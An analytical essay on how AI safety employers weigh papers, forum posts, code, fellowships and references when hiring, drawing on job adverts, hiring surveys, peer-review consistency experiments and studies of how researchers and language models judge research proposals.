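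The two reports don't show that employers moved from counting papers in 2024 to trusting references in 2025 because of AI-written papers, though the signalling models predict roughly that response. The reports draw on different questions put to different people, and the 2025 report's explanation is a shortage of supervisors, not a large number of easily produced papers. The condition "if the quality is the same" also means that employers still have to judge whether the quality is the same. John Teichman, who conducted the 2025 interviews, told a commenter that MATS had not formally assessed how well the 2024 findings held up.

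### How often job adverts ask for publications

Job adverts are a useful check on interviews because employers have to tell applicants what to send. However, the existing datasets can't show how often employers ask for publications. 80,000 Hours labels the jobs on its board by skill. Of the 3,654 AI safety and security jobs it posted between March 2023 and March 2026, 43% were labelled research, 24% policy and 21% software engineering. The research label means that a job calls for research skills, which an applicant might show without a paper.

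The labels suggest that papers don't matter for many jobs, and that a newcomer who spends a year building a publication list is preparing for fewer than half of the jobs on the board. At six AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, information security was the most common label, at 49% of postings, ahead of software engineering at 39% and research at 37%. Across the whole job board, only 9% of leadership jobs had the research label.

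Adverts for research jobs vary in what they accept as evidence of research ability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) came closest to asking for a conventional academic record in *Misuse Red Team*, an advert with a September 2026 deadline. It lists peer-reviewed publications at top machine learning venues as one example of what makes someone a good fit, but UK AISI doesn't expect one person to have everything on the list. UK AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team studying whether people can still monitor advanced models, requires relevant, high-quality work but accepts blog posts and other public contributions as well as papers. In a third advert, UK AISI made evidence of research excellence an essential criterion and accepted technical reports or equivalent work.

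Other employers put less weight on authorship. In its advertisement for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, Anthropic lists significant engineering experience and some part in an empirical AI project first, and includes writing papers only among the extras. For research on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, Anthropic asks for a track record of research contributions. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, welcomes self-taught applicants for *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* but wants people who have designed and run experiments. METR tells applicants for *Member of Technical Staff, Research* that it judges them mainly through work tests, which are tasks it sets.

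Eight adverts from four employers, including one for fine-tuning work discussed below, are far too few to give a percentage. In these adverts, employers ask for proof that someone has done research but mostly leave the form open. A careful forum post or technical report would often meet the wording, but the adverts don't show whether the person reading the application would give it as much credit as a conference paper.

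### Engineering and policy jobs

UK AISI distinguishes between scientists and engineers even within one advert. On the misuse team, scientists choose the questions and are responsible for the conclusions, and the institute expects a strong publication record as evidence that they can do this. Engineers build the systems that make large experiments possible. The transparency team counts open-source contributions as a useful extra for engineers, and training at MATS or a similar programme as one for scientists. For a job fine-tuning models to behave better, Anthropic wants a record of implementing machine learning research, along with a postgraduate degree or equivalent experience.

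A fellowship project is weaker evidence for an engineering job than for a research job. The code behind a twelve-week project may be written by one or two people and run only a few times. Engineers at AI companies have to navigate enormous shared codebases and change them without breaking other people's work. People MATS interviewed said candidates lacked this skill, and some suggested that fellowships let fellows contribute to a large shared codebase where others review their changes. Employers could then see work closer to what the job involves.

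In policy, written work seems to count for even less. BlueDot's composite policy lead has worked directly with government, knows the right people and has turned technical research into memos that officials can act on. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress works. They thought a placement in a congressional office, think tank or agency was far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. The MATS findings come from a small number of governance interviews.

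The 80,000 Hours respondents were more encouraging. They thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and they counted contributions to public consultations, which anyone can make without a job. Research is also relevant to policy work. Of the 890 policy postings on the 80,000 Hours board, 414 also had the research label.

### How much experience employers ask for

Employers may accept research output in place of years of work, so their experience requirements show how much room newcomers have. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight AI safety organisations had open on 17 June 2026. Only 11 listed a minimum level of experience, and the median was four years. About four of the jobs (6%) were open to people early in their careers by the site's definition, and 46% had senior titles.

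AIS Hiring Snapshot's way of classifying jobs probably makes the field look more closed than it is. According to its *Method & limitations* (2026), a job counts as open to early-career applicants only if its title includes a word such as "junior" or "fellow", or if the employer asks for two years' experience or less. UK AISI's misuse team would accept a junior researcher, but its job wouldn't count because the title has no such word and the advert gives no minimum number of years. The 58 jobs without a stated minimum may include others like it. The site also counts every "manager" and "lead" as senior.

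The sample is also lopsided. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and the Center for AI Safety together supplied 39 of the 69 jobs. Redwood Research and the governance institute GovAI supplied none, because their job pages don't have a feed the site can read automatically.

80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) seems more encouraging, with most jobs aimed at people who have one to nine years' experience. Much of the difference comes from how the two sources classify jobs, since one requiring three years' experience is "junior" on the 80,000 Hours board but not early-career in the snapshot. Neither source shows many openings for people with no experience.

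Research may be especially hard to enter. Several people told 80,000 Hours that one to three years of relevant experience plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship could be enough to get hired, but they excluded technical research jobs. According to BlueDot, a "few impressive projects" offer another way in, but its composite profile of a research lead describes a recognised expert with publications and collaborations. Someone with two fellowship papers would find that standard hard to meet.

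### Whether output gets a candidate noticed and references decide the offer

80,000 Hours and MATS may disagree less than they seem to, because 80,000 Hours asked how people could prepare for a job, while MATS asked employers about their hiring constraints. A leader could sensibly tell a stranger to publish and then hire someone a colleague had recommended, since a stranger can write a post next week but can't find a trusted colleague to recommend them that quickly. Besides research papers, the 80,000 Hours respondents recommended blogs, comments, videos and small useful tools, partly to show that an applicant was energetic and reasonable. Their list of people who were hard to find began with chiefs of staff and people with policy experience, and didn't include researchers.

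The two may fit together if public output gets a candidate noticed and references decide the offer. UK AISI's hiring process gives this some support, since the institute reviews applications first and a requirement for visible work would filter candidates mainly at that stage. The MATS report is also consistent with this, as it describes references as richer evidence than publications but doesn't suggest that publications are useless.

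After the initial review, UK AISI lists a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders. It doesn't list references as a stage, though it may well ask for them. METR usually uses some combination of a coding screen, paid take-home tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. At METR, at least, how applicants perform on its own tasks seems to matter more than a paper or a reference.

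References can also matter much earlier in hiring. Employers told 80,000 Hours that they wanted more people with long experience, but 80,000 Hours suspects that they often don't advertise jobs for them. A recommendation may be how a candidate for one of these jobs first gets noticed. Recommendations and papers also partly overlap as signals, since a researcher may recommend someone because of a paper they wrote together.

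The evidence better supports the more modest claim that research output matters most for applicants whom nobody at the organisation knows, and that a reference from a trusted colleague can serve much the same purpose for everyone else. Testing even this would require records of who applied, what they had published, who recommended them and how far they got, which none of these employers has released.

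Employers' preferences could still affect which projects people choose. If a reference counts for more than a paper, a newcomer has reason to choose a well-connected mentor before choosing a research question. Funders also had preferences about projects, and told yams and colleagues in 2024 that they would rather see independent researchers work on a few established directions than propose speculative new ones. Few organisations wanted to hire Connectors at the time, but by late 2025 most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the routine experimental work. Someone who chose a safe project to please employers in 2024 may therefore have been practising routine experimental skills that employers later expected to need less.

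### Structured evaluations and four-week trials

Employers suggested several ways to get better evidence. One was for mentors to give every departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help fellows whose mentors don't know the right employer, and it would give employers direct evidence of independence, which a paper doesn't show.

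Keeping the ratings honest would be difficult. Mentors like their fellows and want them to find jobs, and fellowships advertise how many of their alumni do. If nearly everyone scored nine out of ten for independence, the form would soon be as little use to employers as a professor's recommendation letter. Employers would need to see how each mentor had rated earlier fellows, or ask mentors to rank fellows against one another. Ratings would also have to predict how people perform later, which would need to be checked against fellowship records.

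Some employers also wanted more time with candidates, saying that a three-month fellowship was often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others proposed a four-week work trial. MATS itself presents these views as a paradox, but the two formats would test different things. A four-week trial might show whether someone can work well in a particular team, but it would leave little time to choose a research question, find out that it was a bad one and choose another.

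MATS reports that short trials could screen four to five times as many candidates as a fellowship, but would lose most of the research a fellowship produces. Only about three four-week trials fit into three months, so the estimate presumably also assumes larger groups, which somebody would have to supervise. Four weeks is also a long time for an applicant who already has a job. METR's trial takes two days, and METR pays applicants for it where visa rules and other restrictions allow.

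## How hiring researchers read papers, forum posts and fellowship projects

Most applicants for research jobs don't have a reference from someone the employer knows, so the employer has to judge many of them by their work. Marius Hobbhahn applied for several AI safety jobs in 2022 without getting an offer, then founded Apollo Research and conducted between 70 and 100 interviews in under a year. He describes what he learned in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023).

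### Two candidates who differ by one project

Hobbhahn imagines two candidates for a job in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning, share the organisation's aims and have good ideas for future projects. One has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Hobbhahn thinks this makes a huge difference to the employer, even though three months is very little compared with the five or so years of education each candidate has.

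The main reason is that the employer can judge B's skills from finished work, whereas A has offered only plans. A might still be the better researcher, especially if B's code is poor. But a team that would struggle to recover from a bad hire will tend to prefer the person it knows more about, even if it expects the two to be equally good on average.

Hobbhahn also infers that B probably enjoyed the project, since B then applied for more of the same work. This seems the weakest of his inferences, because someone who did the project only to get the job would apply too. But it does rule out some people who try the work and find it doesn't suit them. Hobbhahn himself was several times convinced that he should work in a particular area, then started a project and quickly found that he didn't enjoy it or wasn't good enough at it.

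Finishing the project and writing it up suggests that B is productive and persistent. The strength of this evidence depends on circumstances the employer may not see, such as whether B had a mentor checking in every week or worked alone in the evenings. Persistence also isn't always a virtue in research. Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, advises newcomers to work in sprints of one or two weeks and to drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it is going very well. Someone who follows this advice may learn a lot but finish only one project.

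Finally, B has a three-month head start and could contribute sooner, even if B wanted the experience only for a CV.

Hobbhahn wrote this before AI agents could do most of the coding for such a project. An employer today would first have to find out how much of the work B did. If B loosely supervised an agent for three months, B may have learned little and shown little skill.

### Conference papers, workshop papers and preprints

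Nanda tells newcomers that public research is their best credential for getting a job, a doctoral place or an informal mentor. He describes hiring as uncertain, with every applicant trying to look like a perfect fit, so employers need evidence that is hard to fake. In his view, good work counts the same whether it comes from a prestigious doctoral programme or from someone working alone.

According to Nanda, a blog post is the simplest format, and turning a good one into a preprint takes little extra effort and makes it much more legible. Workshops have a far lower bar than conferences. A conference paper takes considerably more work and is best written with a co-author who knows the academic conventions. He thinks one is worth aiming for if a newcomer needs credentials, although interpretability researchers care less about peer review than most academics do.

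If Nanda is right that a preprint takes little more effort than a good post, then the preprint adds little evidence of ability, because the research is the same in both. An employer who gives the preprint much more credit is mostly rewarding the candidate for knowing which format to use.

| Output | What an employer can infer | What it tends to hide | How a candidate can inflate it |
|---|---|---|---|
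| Conference paper | Reviewers thought the work sound and new | Which author had the idea and which ran the experiments | Joining a strong team late |
| Workshop paper | The candidate has a presentable result | Whether the result would survive stricter review | Presenting early findings as settled |
| Preprint | The candidate can complete a full paper | Whether anyone independent has checked it | Splitting one study into several papers |
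| Forum post | How the candidate argues and answers critics | Whether the candidate can run experiments | Using AI to pad out a thin idea |
| Code | Whether the experiments run | Whether the candidate wrote or understands it | Publishing large amounts of AI-written code |
| Fellowship project | The candidate can finish research with support | How much the mentor contributed | Relying on the mentor's idea and name |

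Peer review gives an employer a second opinion, but reviewers often disagree, and they see only the finished paper. Nanda lists several ways a paper can look stronger than the research behind it. Researchers may show only their most striking examples, spend far longer tuning their own method than the methods they compare it with, or add complicated steps that contribute nothing. He gives the example of RMU, a technique for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by finding a meaningful direction in the model's internal activity, until later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well.

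An employer with time to read closely can look for signs of care, such as randomly chosen examples, fair comparisons and an honest account of limitations. Nanda says he often thinks well of people who publish careful negative results, and poorly of people who pretend their results are better than they are. Anthropic likewise advertised for an interpretability researcher who enjoys writing up results "even when they're null". But a candidate with a null result first has to pass CV screening, which may be automated.

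### Forum posts and the new rules on AI writing

A forum post can lead an employer to contact a candidate. When people invited Hobbhahn to apply for a job or help with a project, they almost always mentioned one of his public posts. A post also lets an employer see how the author responds to objections in the comments, which a published paper rarely does. Votes are less informative, because readers may be voting for the topic or for an author they already like.

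Good prose used to be modest evidence of clear thinking, but it is weaker evidence now that AI can produce it. An EA Forum moderator describes seeing many posts that look worth reading but contain either no ideas or a couple of bullet points' worth surrounded by repetition. Both main forums for AI safety writing have tightened or revised their rules this year.

In March 2026, LessWrong told authors to put AI-written text in labelled blocks that name the model. The rule also covers text that a model substantially edited, or that a person revised from a model's draft. Light AI edits don't need a label. The site runs posts through a detector and automatically rejects any that score too high for unlabelled AI writing. First-time writers can't use AI text at all, according to an older LessWrong policy that now links to the new one.

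The moderators' reasoning applies to hiring too. They regard a post as testimony, so a reader should be able to ask why the author is so confident about a claim and get a real answer. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement called writing something yourself a "proof-of-work", which AI greatly reduces.

But the rule doesn't require authors to label facts, arguments or examples that they developed with a model's help, as long as they wrote the words themselves. An unlabelled post is therefore some evidence that the candidate wrote the sentences, but much weaker evidence that they thought of the argument, which matters more to most employers.

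The detector can also miss substantial AI involvement. Nanda objected to the LessWrong policy because he often dictates a draft, has Google's Gemini write it up in his style and then edits the result. Moderators replied that four of his posts had scored zero on the detector and were fine. That may be sensible for Nanda, who had done the thinking and stood by the content, but an employer reading a stranger's post can't tell whether the stranger worked the same way. One moderator added that even well-regarded users were surprisingly bad at judging whether they truly stood behind AI-edited text.

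The EA Forum lets authors use AI, but since July 2026 it has used Pangram, a commercial detector, to automatically label posts as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Before that, authors had to disclose AI use themselves, and some added notes to low-effort AI posts claiming they had edited them substantially. Moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a small amount of AI writing would get no label, and the policy doesn't apply to older posts.

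A "mostly AI-written" label on a writing sample should make an employer cautious, but a missing label is less informative, particularly on an old post. These labels matter most for policy candidates, who may have no experiments or code to show alongside their writing.

### Code

Code lets an employer confirm that an experiment exists and examine the experiment itself as well as its results. Nanda encourages researchers to publish their code, data and models where practical, partly because other people are more likely to believe and build on work they can rerun.

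Code written for a small research project is still limited evidence of engineering skill. Nanda says insufficient engineering skill is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers. He expects AI to automate shallow engineering skills sooner than deep ones, such as designing complex software and navigating a large codebase. If he is right, public repositories will increasingly show the skills that matter least. LessWrong also exempts code from its rules on AI output, so a post with carefully labelled text may include code written entirely by an agent.

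Some employers treat a coding project more as preparation for their own tests than as evidence of skill. Apollo Research makes links to work samples optional in its advert for a *Research Scientist/Engineer (Science of Scheming)*, who would study how models come to deceive people. Candidates take a take-home test of about two and a half hours, then three technical interviews based on tasks like those in the job. Apollo says it sets no general coding puzzles and advises candidates to prepare by building evaluations of language models, such as tests of AI agents. Building such a project to show employers would therefore also be practice for the interviews and the job. A repository written by AI might help with the application, but would give the candidate little of that practice.

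### What a fellowship adds to a paper

A fellow can leave with a reference from the mentor as well as a paper. Nanda thinks ordinary references are mostly useless, especially in the United States, because people routinely lie in them. He makes an exception for references from people the employer knows and trusts. He thinks this is one reason programmes like MATS are so valuable, because the mentor often knows people who might hire the fellow.

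Some fellows are mentored at the company that may later hire them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in August 2025 that the Anthropic Fellows programme, alongside MATS, was probably the company's main recruiting route for safety roles. He also recommended it to experienced researchers as one of the best ways to show they have the necessary skills. Hubinger was writing a week before the deadline to encourage applications, so he had a reason to make the programme sound useful. But his account fits Anthropic's report that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work there full-time.

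For Anthropic, the fellowship works much like a four-month trial. Anthropic's researchers supervise the fellows, so the company has little need to judge their ability from a publication. The paper matters more for fellows who apply elsewhere, because employers there must either trust Anthropic's account of them or read what they wrote.

One of Nanda's own hires shows how hard it is to separate the evidence of published papers from that of fellowship work. In an interview recorded in July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that he had persuaded a doctoral student, Josh Engels, to leave his course early and join the DeepMind team. Engels had done "some really fantastic work" in interpretability, and Nanda was already convinced that he was excellent. But Engels had also been one of Nanda's MATS fellows, as Nanda mentions in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* (2025),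 so Nanda had more than published papers to judge him by.

Getting into a fellowship depends on similar evidence. Anthropic (2026) includes a reference check in the first stage of its fellowship applications, which is a problem for newcomers who hope to get their first good reference from the programme. Constellation, which handles those applications, advertised in *Talent Fellows / Contractors* for people to help AI safety organisations hire by reviewing more than 10,000 applications through CV screening, code reviews, technical interviews and reference calls. With so many applications, a reviewer can't spend long on most people's papers.

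A mentor who has better ways to test applicants can take more chances on them. Nanda first invites about 32 applicants to an online programme, then chooses about eight of them for the twelve-week research phase. Seeing their work in the online programme lets him choose people whose CVs would not have stood out. He says he wants the most promising people, "not those who look best on paper", and five of the eight fellows in one of his cohorts had minimal experience of interpretability.

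### Shared papers and famous mentors

Most machine learning papers have several authors. By convention, the first author usually did most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it. The contributions of those in between may range from running half the experiments to attending a few meetings. Hobbhahn warns candidates against joining many projects without contributing, just to become more visible. An employer who counts papers without asking what the candidate did on each one would reward this practice.

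Job titles don't show who did what on a paper either. Anthropic's careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, says that engineers are authors on all the company's papers and often first authors. An employer could easily be wrong to assume that the scientist on a team had the ideas and the engineer carried them out.

A fellowship paper is harder to judge, because a good mentor supplies much of what employers most want in a candidate. Nanda says that mentors suggest research questions, help decide which experiments to run, press fellows to abandon failing projects and look for flaws in the results. He considers coming up with good ideas the hardest skill, and says beginners with a mentor can put off learning it. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas to fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor's help.

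The better a fellow's mentor, the less an employer learns about the fellow from a paper. Nanda reports that people entirely new to interpretability have often published at a top conference after a few months under his supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an able newcomer working alone has a 20% chance of publishing at a top conference and a less able one has a 2% chance. If the two kinds are equally common, a newcomer who publishes alone has a 91% chance of being able (0.20/0.22). With an excellent mentor, the chances of publishing might rise to 80% and 50%, and a newcomer who publishes would then have only a 62% chance of being able (0.80/1.30).

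That calculation leaves out how the fellows were selected. Famous mentors can choose from many applicants, so an employer has some reason to think well of a fellow before reading anything. But that reason is based on the mentor's selection, and would hold even if the project had failed.

A famous co-author doesn't guarantee that a paper is right. Nanda says he is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false.

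### From the CV to the interview

Anthropic advises applicants who have done interesting independent research, written a thoughtful blog post or contributed to open-source software to put it at the top of their CVs, and says about half its technical staff had no previous machine learning experience. Anthropic doesn't rank conference papers above blog posts in this advice. METR's *Careers* describes its tests and interviews but doesn't mention publications.

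Employers may be less open-minded when they have many CVs to screen. In a comment on Hobbhahn's post, Nanda called CV screening "a super noisy process" in which it is easy to favour people with legible credentials. Some of the noise comes from candidates who don't make their relevant work prominent. Hobbhahn had told people rejected at this stage that they clearly weren't ready, but softened this to "might not be there yet" after reading the comment.

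Nanda asks applicants to his MATS stream to complete a ten-hour task, and says he learns far more from it than from a CV. He accepts many people whose CVs look mediocre and rejects many whose CVs look good. This is compatible with his advice that public work is the best credential, because a candidate can show the same paper to every employer, while a work task usually helps with only one application. If all 2,203 applicants to MATS for summer 2026 had done a ten-hour task, they would have spent about eleven working years on it in total. But a three-month project takes each person roughly 500 hours, so employers who want to reduce wasted effort might do better to set more tasks and expect fewer projects.

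In their guide to AI safety interviews, Yong and Joseph, a former Astra fellow and a programme manager at Constellation, tell candidates to expect questions about their projects, such as why they designed an experiment as they did, what they assumed and which results surprised them. Interviewers may also ask what the candidate would do differently and which experiment should come next. A fellow who followed a mentor's instructions might describe the method well but struggle to explain why the team rejected the obvious alternative.

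The interviewer may also push back on the candidate's conclusions. Yong and Joseph advise candidates to hold their position when the objection is weak and change it when the objection is good, because the interviewer is often testing whether they can tell the difference. In other interviews, candidates get an open-ended problem, such as how to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Answering one is harder to rehearse than describing a finished paper. To answer well, a candidate might start by restating the problem, then say what they would need to know, propose a first step and admit what remains uncertain.

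Interviewers can also ask candidates who did what. Hobbhahn found that most candidates were honest about their limitations when he asked specific questions, and that he could quickly find the limits of their expertise by asking good ones. He thinks it is very hard to fake being a good machine learning engineer for 60 minutes. Candidates who oversell themselves usually face an interviewer who has done far more interviews than they have.

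Hobbhahn may be too confident about this. Interviewers don't know about the exaggerations they miss, and they rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done. He also came to see hiring as fair partly because, whenever he learned who had got a job he wanted, that person seemed an obviously better fit, which is easy to think once the decision is known. Still, the decisions had gone against him, so he had little reason to flatter the employers.

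Interviews can also affect what candidates work on next. In a final interview in 2022, Hobbhahn couldn't answer some detailed questions about the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He knew immediately that he wouldn't get the job, but the questions led him to think harder about the problem and change his research agenda.

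## Experiments on how reliably reviewers judge research

An employer who credits a candidate for a conference paper is trusting the reviewers' judgment. If other reviewers would have rejected the paper, its acceptance was partly luck, and the employer learns less from it about the candidate. The argument for asking applicants for better papers instead of more papers has the same weakness, because it relies on reviewers at selective conferences being able to recognise good work.

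### When two committees review the same paper

NeurIPS has tested its own reviewers at least twice. In 2014 the conference's programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, split the programme committee in two and had both halves review the same 166 papers, about 10% of submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran a larger version as chairs in 2021, which they describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They chose 10% of papers at random, duplicated them and gave the copies to separate committees. The reviewers did not know about the experiment and could not see the authors' names.

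| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees disagreed on 23% of submissions, and half the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. Both figures come from the same decisions. The disagreement rate is lower because most submissions were rejected by both committees, and each of those counts as an agreement. In 2021, both committees accepted 99 papers, and another 203 were accepted by only one.

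Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that two committees choosing at random would have agreed on only 23.5% of the papers they accepted. The reviewers did better than chance, but by less than some researchers had expected.

Many of the disputed papers were close calls, which a CV wouldn't show. The 2021 chairs showed senior reviewers the other committee's reviews and asked why the decisions differed. In 48% of the responses, the senior reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

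In 2021, the two committees disagreed about papers recommended for a "spotlight" about as often as they did about ordinary acceptances. A spotlight is an honour that the conference gives to selected papers, and candidates can list it on their CVs. The committees made 48 spotlight recommendations between them, and in 26 of those cases (54%) the other committee rejected the paper. For papers accepted without any special honour, the figure was 51%. The other committee accepted all six papers recommended for a full talk, the highest honour, but six is too few to conclude much. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that making the conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

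Rejection is also weak evidence of a paper's quality. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Even co-authors comparing papers they had written together disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time.

Both experiments took place before ChatGPT, when writing a polished paper still took a good deal of work. They indicate how much human reviewers disagreed then, but reviewing at today's conferences could be more or less consistent.

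### The same manuscript under different names

Unlike reviewers at NeurIPS, employers can see who wrote a paper. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how much an author's name affects reviewers' judgments. They submitted a manuscript by two of their team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and the young researcher Sabiou Inoua, to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* and invited people to review it.

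Some invitations named only Smith, some named only Inoua and some gave no name. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, 38.5% of those who saw Smith's name agreed to review the paper, compared with 30.7% of those who saw no name and 28.5% of those who saw Inoua's.

People who are keen to review a laureate's paper might also be kinder to it. For the next step, the team therefore used only the 313 people who had agreed to review without seeing a name, and randomly gave each of them one of three versions. Of those who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Showing an unknown author's name therefore hurt the paper more than showing no name.

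This was one manuscript in one field, and Smith is a founder of experimental economics, so his name probably had an unusually large effect at that journal. Other kinds of status may matter less. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, a preregistered experiment, had 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rate abstracts that named high-status or lower-status countries and universities, and found weak effects. If AI safety readers behave similarly, a fellow gains more from having a famous mentor's name on a paper than from having the fellowship's name on it.

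Huber and colleagues never showed reviewers both names together, as readers usually see them when a junior researcher publishes with a well-known mentor. The mentor's name would probably persuade more people to read the paper and improve their opinion of it, but it might not improve their opinion of the junior researcher. Huber and colleagues took their question from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. An employer could admire a fellow's paper but attribute its best ideas to the mentor, and would sometimes be right.

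A reader may mark down a paper by a junior researcher working alone because the name is unfamiliar. Employers can hide candidates' names on a work test, which they can't do with a published paper.

### How far AI safety researchers agree about proposals

The reviewers in these experiments judged machine learning papers or a finance manuscript. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to judge research proposals in their own field. This is closer to the judgement a mentor makes when choosing fellows.

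Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing safety tests miss. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the proposal was as good as one from a full-time AI safety researcher. They first scored the proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

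The researchers agreed 53% of the time before the discussions, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion. In those cases, which were 65 of the 353 comparisons, it was 68%.

For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal in 77% of these clear cases. Someone choosing fellows also has to decide unclear cases, where the researchers in the experiment did no better than chance.

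Reviewers may agree more in real hiring than these researchers did. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and some were judging work outside their speciality. The proposals had also been through several rounds of filtering, so they probably differed less in quality than real applications, some of which are plainly bad.

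More time would settle only some of the disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. When a proposal raises disagreements like these, the applicant's evaluation depends partly on who reads it.

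Readers may also prefer ideas like their own. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. They favoured ideas that resembled theirs, and cared more about whether an idea was probably true than whether it was new. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so these findings may not apply to AI safety. If they do, applicants have another reason to keep their research close to the reader's own.

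### Whether language models judge research any better

Fellowships with thousands of applicants already use language models for screening, so it matters whether the models judge research better than human reviewers do. On TASTE, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and every other model scored within the range of chance.

With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the ranking of the models means little. Some of the models' errors came from the order of the proposals rather than from taste, since swapping two proposals could change a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points.

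The wording of the instructions can matter even more. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests models on research proposals labelled from reviews at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, and also compares the models with experts who judged the proposals afresh. By the experts' standard, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older model, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones, because it approved nearly everything. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. A programme that screens applicants with a model could therefore change who gets through by rewording the prompt.

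Training models on human ratings may help. Evans trained a fairly small model on the scientists' ratings, and it predicted their judgements up to 27% better than leading general models did. A fellowship could similarly train a model on its mentors' past decisions, though the model would learn the mentors' prejudices along with their expertise.

Some of the models may also have been right where they disagreed with the researchers. TASTE measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research.

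### How far one acceptance should move an employer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of applicants are able. A committee accepts 45% of the papers that able applicants submit and 15% of the papers that less able applicants submit. These rates are close to the 49% and 15% at which a NeurIPS committee in 2021 accepted papers that the other committee had accepted or rejected. An acceptance is three times as likely for an able applicant (0.45/0.15), so it triples the odds that the applicant is able:

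one acceptance: (0.30/0.70) × 3 = 1.29, or a 56% chance

three acceptances: (0.30/0.70) × 3³ = 11.6, or a 92% chance

An applicant with one accepted paper is slightly more likely than not to be capable. An applicant with three is very likely to be capable, but only if they submitted exactly three papers and the decisions were independent. Employers often can't tell whether either condition holds.

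CVs list acceptances and leave out rejections. In this example, a rejection multiplies the odds that an applicant is able by 0.55/0.85, or about 0.65. An applicant with three acceptances from eight submissions has a 57% chance of being able, about the same as someone who submitted one paper and got it in. Resubmitting also makes an acceptance weaker evidence of ability. If everyone can send a paper to up to three conferences in turn, 83% of able applicants' papers eventually get in, compared with 39% of less able applicants' papers. One acceptance then raises the chance that an applicant is able from 30% to only 48%.

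Decisions on an applicant's papers are less independent when the papers share a mentor. Suppose a quarter of less able applicants have mentors so good that committees accept 45% of their papers, while the rest have only 5% accepted. The average for less able applicants is still 15%, so one acceptance is as strong evidence of ability as before. But nearly all the less able applicants with three acceptances will have excellent mentors, and more papers written with the same mentor can't help employers distinguish them from able applicants.

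| What the employer sees | Chance that the applicant is able |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% |
| One rejection | 22% |
| One acceptance after up to three attempts | 48% |
| One acceptance at the first attempt | 56% |
| Three acceptances from eight submissions | 57% |
| Three acceptances from three, all with one mentor | 63% |
| Three acceptances from three, independent | 92% |

In the shared-mentor case, the estimate can't rise much above 63%, however many papers the applicant and mentor publish together. An employer would learn more from one paper written without the mentor than from a fourth written with the mentor. Employers could also ask how many papers an applicant has submitted, though an applicant with many rejections would have little reason to answer honestly.

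### What employers can learn beyond the verdict

Besides looking at whether a conference accepted a paper, employers can read it, ask the author about it in an interview and compare it with the author's other work. None of these experiments observed a hiring decision, so they can't show how much these checks make up for unreliable reviewing.

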